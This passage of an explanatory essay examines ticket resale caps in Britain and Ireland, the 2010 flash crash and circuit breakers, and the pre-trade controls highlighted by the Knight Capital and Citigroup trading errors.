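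Named tickets also create a problem for people who fall ill or change their plans. At the 2012 London Olympics, which restricted resale, many seats stayed empty, largely because corporate sponsors didn't use their tickets. An organizer can refund unwanted tickets and offer them to the next person, much as the batch system does with canceled appointments. Resale companies have fought resale restrictions. eBay and StubHub helped fund the Fan Freedom Project, a US lobbying group that defends ticket holders' right to resell.

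### Britain's resale cap

A resale cap lets people resell a ticket they can't use, but not at a profit. This reduces B to zero in the comparison between p × B and C, at least for anyone who obeys the cap. A reseller with a thousand accounts would then gain nothing from winning a thousand tickets.

On December 1, 2026, the UK government said it would introduce a bill on ticket resale within weeks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026) sets out the plan. Nobody will be allowed to resell a ticket for more than its original price plus unavoidable fees, such as the service charge. The law will also cap resale platforms' fees, so that a platform can't sell a £100 ticket for £100 and add a £150 fee. Individuals will not be allowed to resell more tickets than the original sale let them buy.

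Resale platforms will have to monitor and enforce these rules, which also cover social media companies that facilitate sales to UK fans. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, will be able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. This makes the platforms the main point of control, because a broker can open new accounts in an afternoon, while only a few resale sites attract large numbers of buyers, and those sites risk large fines.

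The CMA has found that typical markups on resale sites can exceed 50%. *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Scalping Ban; Will US Follow?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the ban could take effect by mid-2027. It also reports that the resale company Viagogo criticized the accelerated timetable and said the bill avoids a wider inquiry into the dominance of primary ticket sellers. Viagogo has an obvious interest in saying so, but a resale cap does nothing about high original prices or the market power of the company that sets the fees.

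### What happened in Ireland

Since 2021, Ireland has banned resale above the original price for tickets to designated venues and events. Offenders face fines of up to €100,000 or two years in prison, and the police are responsible for enforcing the ban. Two years later they had not prosecuted anyone, and one resale site was offering tickets to Taylor Swift's Dublin concerts for €4,454, according to Bolton's *Nobody has been prosecuted for 'ticket touting' in Ireland despite legislation*. There had still been no prosecutions by May 2026, when *'Make an example of touts'* (Wilson, 2026) reported that resellers were flouting the ban and making large profits.

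Yet the law seems to have changed what the biggest sites do. When Oasis toured in 2025, resale sites listed tickets for all of the more than 40 dates except the two in Dublin, according to IQ Magazine's *Secondary schooling*. Adam Webb of the FanFair Alliance, which campaigns against ticket resale for profit, credited the simplicity of the Irish law. A large company with a reputation and assets in Europe has much more reason than a small site based elsewhere to obey a law that nobody has yet enforced in court.

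Two concerts by one band are weak evidence, and missing listings don't prove that nobody resold tickets at a profit, because some sales may have moved to private messages or social media groups. Still, Ireland's experience suggests the UK is right to put the duty on platforms, including social media, rather than expecting police to pursue individual sellers.

### The dispute over caps and fraud

Brian Shearer of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, proposes a similar law for the United States in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (2026). The law would ban resale above face value and cap platforms' fees at 10%. Rhode Island already has both measures. In 2026 Vermont enacted a resale cap of 10% above face value, and the council in Washington, DC, passed one too.

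Shearer estimates that resale above face value costs US audiences $4.9 billion a year, while sales below face value save them $414 million, for a net cost of about $4.5 billion. Excess fees add $6.8 billion. Fees therefore account for about 60% of the $11 billion in the title, and a resale cap alone would address less than half of that total.

Audiences also wouldn't keep all of the $4.5 billion. Organizers might raise their prices once they could no longer blame brokers for expensive tickets. A cap doesn't add seats, so if one fan gets a ticket for $100 instead of $250, another who would have paid $250 may not get in. Bhave and Budish cite research by the economists Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen, who found that resale has costs but also brings substantial benefits by moving tickets to people who want them more. A cap keeps that benefit when someone who can't attend sells at face value,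 but it blocks sales by owners who would give up a seat only for a higher price.

Shearer replies that resale often moves tickets to wealthier fans rather than more eager ones. Economists usually defend high prices because they encourage suppliers to produce more, but here the extra money goes to brokers and doesn't lead the band to add another night. This is a strong argument against professional brokers, but it is less convincing against a fan who bought one ticket and would happily sell it for $250 and stay home.

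The most practical objection to a cap is that it will push buyers toward fraud. If a ticket is worth $250 to many people and legitimate sites can't list it for more than $100, some of those people will turn to strangers on social media. A stranger can demand $250 for a real ticket or take the money for one that doesn't exist, and the buyer has no platform to ask for a refund.

Pearson's *Ticket resales*, an economics blog post, cites possible evidence from Ireland, where the online bank Revolut reported an 80% increase in ticket scams when tickets went on sale for an American football game in Dublin in September 2025. But a rare and popular event attracts scammers with or without a cap, and the figure isn't compared with one for a similar event in a country that allows resale for profit. Fraud was also a problem in Ireland before the ban. Ticketmaster Ireland told the government during an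 earlier consultation that it had set up a fraud investigation unit in 2015, after fake tickets turned up at Ed Sheeran's concerts in Dublin.

Shearer considers the danger overblown because digital tickets are harder to counterfeit than paper ones, banks can refund card payments, and ticket fraud is relatively minor. Secure tickets and card refunds help less when a buyer sends a bank transfer to someone who has no ticket. The fraud warning is plausible, but nobody has shown that the extra fraud would outweigh the benefits of a cap. Britain could test this much better if the government starts recording ticket scams now, by event and by where the buyer found the seller, and continues after the ban takes effect.

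## The 2010 flash crash and market circuit breakers

A trading program can do its damage before anyone notices a problem, whereas a concert organizer has weeks to cancel bots' ticket orders or check names at the door. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a set amount. The early ones gave people time to think during a crash that lasted all day. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour without triggering the market-wide halts.

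### How an order book works

For each product, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists unfilled orders to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the highest-priced buy orders are for 300 contracts at 1,100.00 and 200 more at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 400 contracts at once takes all 300 at the first price and 100 at the second, so the price falls to 1,099.75. The same sale pushes the price down further when the book has fewer orders. If two orders have the same price, the exchange usually fills the one that arrived first, which rewards speed.

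Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. Market makers trade with both by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference. They aim to resell quickly because they don't want to own much. If sellers keep coming and no other buyers appear, market makers lower their prices or stop buying.

### Halts designed for a slower crash

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The next year, US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts of one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and two hours if it fell 400. Halts that long made sense for a decline that took most of a day, because brokers could use the time to phone clients, find out who could pay and look for buyers.

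Thresholds set in points became stricter as share prices rose. When the halts were first triggered, on October 27, 1997, the lower threshold was 350 points, a fall of about 4.5%. Exchanges later switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, as Donohue (2010) recounts in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, testimony to regulators by the chief executive of the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell by just under 10%, and by that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

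### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

Two US regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, spent almost five months reconstructing the day. They released their joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the CME's electronic platform. Each contract was worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about Greek government debt had already pushed shares down, and the E-mini's order book held less than half as many buy orders as it had that morning.

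At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

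High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, later revised) identified 16 such accounts among the more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that day. These accounts had made up about a third of the volume over the previous three days. They bought around 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, then began selling them aggressively.

Many of the buyers were other high-frequency traders, who didn't want the contracts either. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while their combined holdings changed by only 200.

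By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. According to Donohue, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in half a second, the last six of those points in five milliseconds (a blink takes at least 100).

At that moment an automatic safeguard on the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them until trading resumed with an auction. The first price was slightly higher than the last one before the pause. Three minutes later the E-mini had risen by 40 points, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its 2:32 price.

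Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could check the data. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at any available price once a share falls to a certain level. Some of these orders were executed against "stub quotes," offers at absurd prices that market makers had posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at about $40 at 2:46, and less than two minutes later they traded at one cent.

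The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a falling stock, and applied it to Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m. Orders went to other exchanges without such a rule, where 83 seconds later the price reached $39.37, down from about $60.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The stock exchanges canceled these trades that evening, though the CME canceled none of its own. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15.99 got it back, but a sale at $16.01 stood. Cancellations also discourage buying in a crash, because a trader who buys at a very low price and resells at a higher one may have the purchase canceled but still have to honor the sale.

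### How trading back and forth sped up the selling

Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. Volume is a reasonable gauge when buyers want to keep what they buy, but the program also counted every trade between firms reselling the same contract to each other.

Suppose that other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades within that minute, counting the sale itself. If a buyer keeps the contract, *k* is 1. If 11 fast traders buy it in turn and the last one sells it to a buyer who keeps it, *k* is 12. The volume each minute is then

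next minute's volume = 10,000 + *k* × 9% × this minute's volume

The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute if it starts after a minute with a volume of 10,000.

| Minute | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,055 |

Over four minutes, the program sells about two and a half times as many contracts in the last column as in the first, although there are no additional buyers who want to keep them. When *k* is 5, the selling levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. If *k* is above 11.1 (1 divided by 9%), each sale creates enough volume to trigger more than one further sale, and the selling speeds up until something interrupts it.

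Nobody has measured *k* for May 6, and other traders' volume was not constant. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was almost eight times its level earlier in the day. The program also kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 faster, in about the next six minutes, while prices rose. Prices could recover despite its selling once enough people wanted to buy.

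### The dispute over the cause

The SEC and CFTC jointly blamed the crash on a large, badly designed sale in an already nervous market. Trading volume is the wrong measure of the sale's size, for the same reason that it was the wrong guide for the program. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, which is the basis for one objection that the sale was too small to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues grouped traders by how they behaved and found that as prices fell, sales by investors reducing their holdings exceeded purchases by investors adding to theirs by about 34,000 contracts. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000. Traders who moved between markets bought most of the difference, for example by buying the E-mini and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

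Accounts also differ on how forcefully the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. A study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that about half of the program's orders were to sell immediately at the best available price.

#### High-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In their example, buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00, and the price looks likely to drop to 999.75. Fast traders sell 100 contracts to those buyers, then immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. They make $1,250 if the selling continues and they buy the contracts back at the lower price, and they can usually get out at the price where they started if it stops. The slower market makers who bought at 1,000.00 lose money.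 Over time they protect themselves by holding smaller positions, so they can absorb less of a very large sale.

The trading data support this account for ordinary days. From May 3 to 5, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales that filled an existing buy order, but 55% of those that used up the last 100 contracts before the price fell. On May 6 these figures fell to 26% and 39% because other traders made more of these sales. The price also dropped a step about three times as often as on a normal day, so using up the last contracts may have done more damage that day, even though high-frequency traders accounted for a smaller share of it.

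Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues shifted their emphasis in the final version of *The Flash Crash*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2017. Their main finding was that high-frequency traders did not change how they bought and sold as prices fell. This counts against the idea that these traders panicked or abandoned the market. It is compatible with the earlier conclusion, since the same way of trading can do much more harm when there are few buyers and sellers than it does in a calm market. Outside researchers probably cannot check either version because the account data are confidential.

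#### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he did not intend to fill in order to mislead other traders. According to prosecutors, Sarao's software kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. On May 6 the orders were worth up to $200 million and made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders in the book. The software changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times.

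Spoofing is easier on a large scale when changing an order takes no effort. It works because other traders treat a big sell order as evidence that somebody wants to sell. A person updating that order by hand would soon make a mistake and have it filled.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had deceived other traders, but no court had to decide whether the crash would have happened without his spoofing.

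Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that the crash probably would have happened without Sarao's orders. They examined every order message for the E-mini, timed to the thousandth of a second, and found heavy sell orders well away from the current price, as the charges described. But across several days, imbalances in orders that far from the price had almost no connection with its next move. They also argued that Sarao could not have foreseen a crash. They conceded that they couldn't see how other firms' programs worked, so they couldn't rule out that some reacted to the fake orders by withdrawing.

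Sarao canceled the layered orders at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. If they had been holding the price down directly, removing them should have supported it. They might still have weakened demand over the preceding hours. The best-supported explanation remains that a large sale in a thin market caused the crash and high-frequency trading accelerated it, with Sarao contributing a small amount at most.

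#### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

Donohue credits the pause with helping to turn the market, as do Kirilenko and colleagues. The timing is striking, and there is a plausible mechanism. A buyer who enters an order in a falling market risks being the only one there, but a pause and an auction let buyers' orders build up before any of them trade. The CME's five-second pause was a long time for trading software but, unlike the hour-long halts of 1988, far too short for a committee to meet.

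Aldrich and colleagues suggested another possible explanation for the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund reached the public data feed later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders who couldn't tell current prices from old ones had good reason to stay out, and the labels may have brought them back. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so one afternoon's data can't easily separate their effects.

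### New price bands and lower thresholds

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause, on every exchange at once, for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. This closed the gap between exchanges' rules that had let Procter & Gamble's shares fall. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes. But the new pause began only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistaken order could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally.

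In 2013 exchanges began to replace the pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which stops the bad trade itself. It takes a share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades too far above or below it. The main limits are:

- 5% for shares in large companies and for some heavily traded funds
- 10% for most other shares above $3
- 20% for shares between 75 cents and $3, with wider limits below that

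For large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. If the best buy or sell order stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes.

If this system had existed in 2010 and Accenture had averaged $40, nobody could have sold it below $38. A stop-loss order would have waited at that price instead of trading at a cent. The share could still have fallen a long way in several steps, because the band follows the average down. Price bands also do nothing about the faulty order itself. That is the job of pre-trade controls, which can block an order before it reaches the exchange.

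The market-wide halts changed in 2013 as well. They now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

- 7% halts all trading for 15 minutes
- 13% halts it for another 15 minutes
- 20% closes the market for the day

The first two circuit breakers apply only before 3:25 p.m. At its low on May 6, 2010, the S&P 500 was down more than 8%, so today's rules would have halted trading for about as long as the market actually took to recover.

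### The record since 2013

Donohue had warned in June 2010 that pausing individual shares could disrupt products based on many shares. This happened on August 24, 2015. After a night of heavy selling in Asia and Europe, many US shares opened late or far below their previous price. SEC staff counted 1,278 limit up-limit down pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Market makers value these funds using the prices of the shares they hold. With many of those prices missing, they bought only at a large discount or not at all. Some funds fell by a third while the shares they held fell by around a tenth. The pauses also slowed some funds' recovery, since the bands block sharp rises too.

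The S&P 500 fell about 5% that morning, so the market-wide halt never took effect. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares, and now extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still far apart.

The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Falls of 7% in the S&P 500 stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, three times within minutes of the opening. On the first three days the index closed lower than where it had been halted, and on March 16 it closed down 12%. The halts evidently didn't end the decline, but the one-cent trades of 2010 did not recur, and losses never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. Its members had designed and run the system, and nobody can observe the same four days without halts, so the claim that the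 halts calmed the market is harder to accept than the conclusion that they did no serious harm.

Halts based on the previous close also miss a crash that spans several days. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 lost more than 10% in two days. Neither day's fall reached 7%, so trading continued.

Price bands also depend on software. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange halted the shares and canceled the trades, much as exchanges had done in 2010.

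#### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently used its trading halts far more often than the United States. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the thresholds as 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction that sets a single price. The third closes the market. A milder measure, called a sidecar, stops only program trading and lasts five minutes. It applies when futures on the main share index fall at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

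On July 28 the main index, the KOSPI, opened 5.3% down, and the exchange used the sidecar early in the session. By 10:16 a.m. the index had fallen 8%, triggering the full halt. Trading halted again the next day at 12:31 p.m. (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*). On October 15 both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market stopped for 20 minutes (Silva, 2026, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*). The halt on November 6, the year's tenth, came three minutes after the opening (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*). The exchange used the sidecar again on two consecutive trading days later that month.

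News reports linked most of these falls to doubts about spending on AI, which matters greatly to South Korea's chipmakers. A flash crash without news can reverse as soon as buyers return, but investors who have decided that a chip company is worth less will still think so 20 minutes later. Ten halts in a year don't show that the system is failing, because a halt only gives investors time and can't make them want to buy.

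### The magnet effect

Circuit breakers could also cause some of the selling they interrupt. If traders fear that the market will close before they can sell, they may rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect.

An investor might think the price will recover by 1% if trading continues, but expect to lose 5% if the market closes before they sell. If the chance of closure is 10%, waiting brings an expected gain of 0.9% and an expected loss of 0.5%, so the investor waits. At 30%, the expected gain is 0.7% and the expected loss is 1.5%, so the investor sells. Selling becomes the better choice once the chance of closure exceeds one in six. Each investor who sells pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of closure for everyone else.

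The most famous example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market triggered both halts on the first day, with about six minutes of trading between them. On January 7 it fell 5% within 13 minutes of opening. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in less than two minutes, which closed the market before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the system that night. Their spokesman said the system had not been the main cause of the fall, but acknowledged a magnet effect.

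Something similar may have happened in the United States on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in less than 25 minutes, which closed the market early.

These cases are suggestive, but a market that has just fallen 5% usually has many people trying to sell, and would often keep falling even without a threshold. So researchers have to show that prices speed up near a limit by more than their existing momentum would explain. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues tested for this on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move at most 7% a day. They found that prices accelerated strongly toward the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower one.

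In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such acceleration on the Spanish stock exchange. Prices near a limit tended to slow down or turn back. One likely reason for the difference is that a share that reached its limit in Spain went into an auction lasting a few minutes, while in Taiwan it could not trade beyond the limit until the next day. Traders have much less reason to rush if they can trade again soon. The US working group likewise found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020, when the approaching halt was only 15 minutes long.

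Theory gives some support to both sides. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, models a market where reaching a price threshold ends trading for the day. In the model, the threshold lowers prices, makes them more volatile as they approach it, and raises the chance that they reach it. The result depends on traders being unable to adjust their holdings after the market closes, so it applies more to China's 7% rule than to a short pause.

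China's thresholds were also unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end the day's trading. In the United States, the second halt, also temporary, is set six points below the first, and the market closes for the day at 13 points below the first.

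## Knight Capital and checks on orders before they reach the market

Halts and price bands protect other investors from faulty orders that have already reached the market. They do much less for the firm that sent the orders, which can ruin itself within an hour. Ordinary supervision, in which a regulator examines a broker's records and fines it for breaches, comes later still. It depends on errors building up slowly enough for someone to catch them, and on the broker still being in business.

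The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A clerk placing one order a minute would need 250 eight-hour days to send that many.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Only registered brokers can be members of US stock exchanges, so other investors' orders have to go through a broker, which can check them first. But by 2010, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, with no checks beforehand. By one estimate, this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

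The SEC ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. A broker must now have automatic pre-trade controls that reject an order if:

- it would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital
- its price or size looks wrong, or it seems to duplicate another order
- it would break a rule that applies before trading, such as a trading halt

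The rule also covers trades that brokers make for themselves. With narrow exceptions, a broker must control the checks directly and can't rely on a customer's promise to run them. The broker must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Credit limits apply to all the orders a customer has sent, including those that haven't traded yet. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit sends 50 orders of $100,000 each in a tenth of a second. A check that counted only completed trades might let all 50 through before the first confirmation came back. A check that counts orders would stop the customer after ten. Since some strategies cancel most of their orders, brokers may count unfilled orders at a discount based on how many usually trade, provided they keep testing that estimate.

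Brokers had to comply from July 2011, but the SEC (2011) gave them until the end of November to build and test the credit and capital limits.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm nearly put itself out of business on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

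The fault was in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the setting that had turned on Power Peg, so that it would turn on the new code.

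Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm while it was turned off.

In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

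When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 of those stocks, and their prices moved by over 10%.

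Senior staff saw large positions building up but couldn't tell where they came from. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss pushed Knight "to the edge of bankruptcy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight merged with another trading firm the year after the loss.

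The $12 million penalty was the first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). It was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost from the error, so it gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. Penalties would probably do more good if regulators found weak controls before an accident.

### The controls Knight lacked

Knight had several chances to prevent the loss or keep it small.

| Missing control | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
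|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after the 2005 change, or deleting it | Years earlier | No faulty function left to turn on |
| A second technician to check the installation | Late July | Knight finds the missed server |
| A procedure for acting on the error emails | From 8:01 a.m. | Almost 90 minutes to fix the fault |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Just after 9:30 | The router stops sending extra orders |
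| A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Soon after 9:30 | The loss stays small, whatever the cause |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | The first few minutes | A shorter failure, with no repairs during live trading |

The capital limit is especially valuable because it works even if nobody has identified the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades ended up. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed it in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The screen staff used to monitor positions gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

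The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the requirements, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed only the system involved. Knight lacked the pre-trade controls the rule required, so its failure is weak evidence against such controls and much better evidence that regulators shouldn't rely on firms to certify themselves.

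### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. A price feed was down that morning, and the system used a price of −1 instead. The box the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure expected for a $58 million sale.

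A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, says that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The trader dismissed the others with one click. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

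By then, the hard blocks, which applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, had stopped $248 billion of the sale. Another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. The rest went to an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, and automatic checks suspended $163 billion of orders once trading began. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, 14 minutes after entering it. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

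### Why the trader's approval was a weak check

At three seconds each, reading all 711 warnings would have taken more than half an hour. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that problems with market data and price limits frequently triggered such pop-ups. People get used to dismissing warnings when most of them are harmless. Internal auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders in the region overrode the warnings.

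Citigroup also asked the person who had made the mistake to confirm the order. The trader believed it was for $58 million, and the faulty display supported that belief. The final box showed the true scale, so the trader could have caught the error there, but a control that depends on someone reading the last of several boxes will sometimes fail.

The trader eventually caught the error at 9:07, when he or she looked at a separate risk system and saw a rapidly growing bet against European shares instead of a bet in their favor. A desk covering for absent colleagues had received 284 alerts about oversized orders and hadn't acted on them, even as its staff called around to ask why the market was falling. Human review seems to work better when reviewers see new information than when they reconfirm what they have just typed.

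A hard limit on the whole basket would have canceled the order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. Even this limit was 69 times the intended sale, so a $580 million order, the result of typing one extra zero, would have passed. Hard limits must allow a desk's largest genuine trades, so catching smaller mistakes still depends on people reading warnings.

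Automatic controls need maintenance too. During the market turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup loosened one of its controls, raising the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. It didn't review the change until after the 2022 error. In January 2021 Citigroup decided to turn off a check it considered redundant, and a software bug also disabled the control on duplicate orders. That May its system sent more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's own monitors didn't, because the disabled control produced no alerts.

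### Testing and emergency stops in Europe

The Market Access Rule focuses on orders as they leave the broker. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) starts earlier, with the trading algorithm. A firm must test the algorithm separately from live trading, and a designated person must authorize its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of products traded, the size and number of orders, and the number of markets used. Once a year, it must run its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

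Testing the new code would not have been enough to save Knight, because it worked on the seven servers that had it. The EU requirement that a designated person review every material change to live systems is closer to what Knight needed, if the review covers the installation. Tests can also miss faults in how systems work together. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them.

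The EU also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that a system is still subject to these rules when a human signs off on an order, if a computer has chosen the order's price, timing or size. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends warnings that traders can override.

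Firms must also have an emergency stop, or "kill functionality," that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every market. To cancel selectively, they must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. A stop can't reverse completed trades, so staff have to use it early, and they need guidance on when to do so. Knight had given its technicians no such guidance. Citigroup's trader knew what to cancel but needed several attempts, and more than three minutes passed between the first sign of trouble and the cancellation.

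### Evidence, cost and delay

Most evidence on how well pre-trade controls work comes from individual failures. These are informative about particular controls, but they don't show how often controls prevent a disaster, because orders that brokers block rarely become news. After the Citigroup error, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust."

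Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, but even there the benefit was smaller than that figure suggests. The algorithm was selling slowly and sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. At the same rate, the blocked orders would have added about $1.8 billion of sales, which would still have more than doubled the amount Citigroup sold by mistake.

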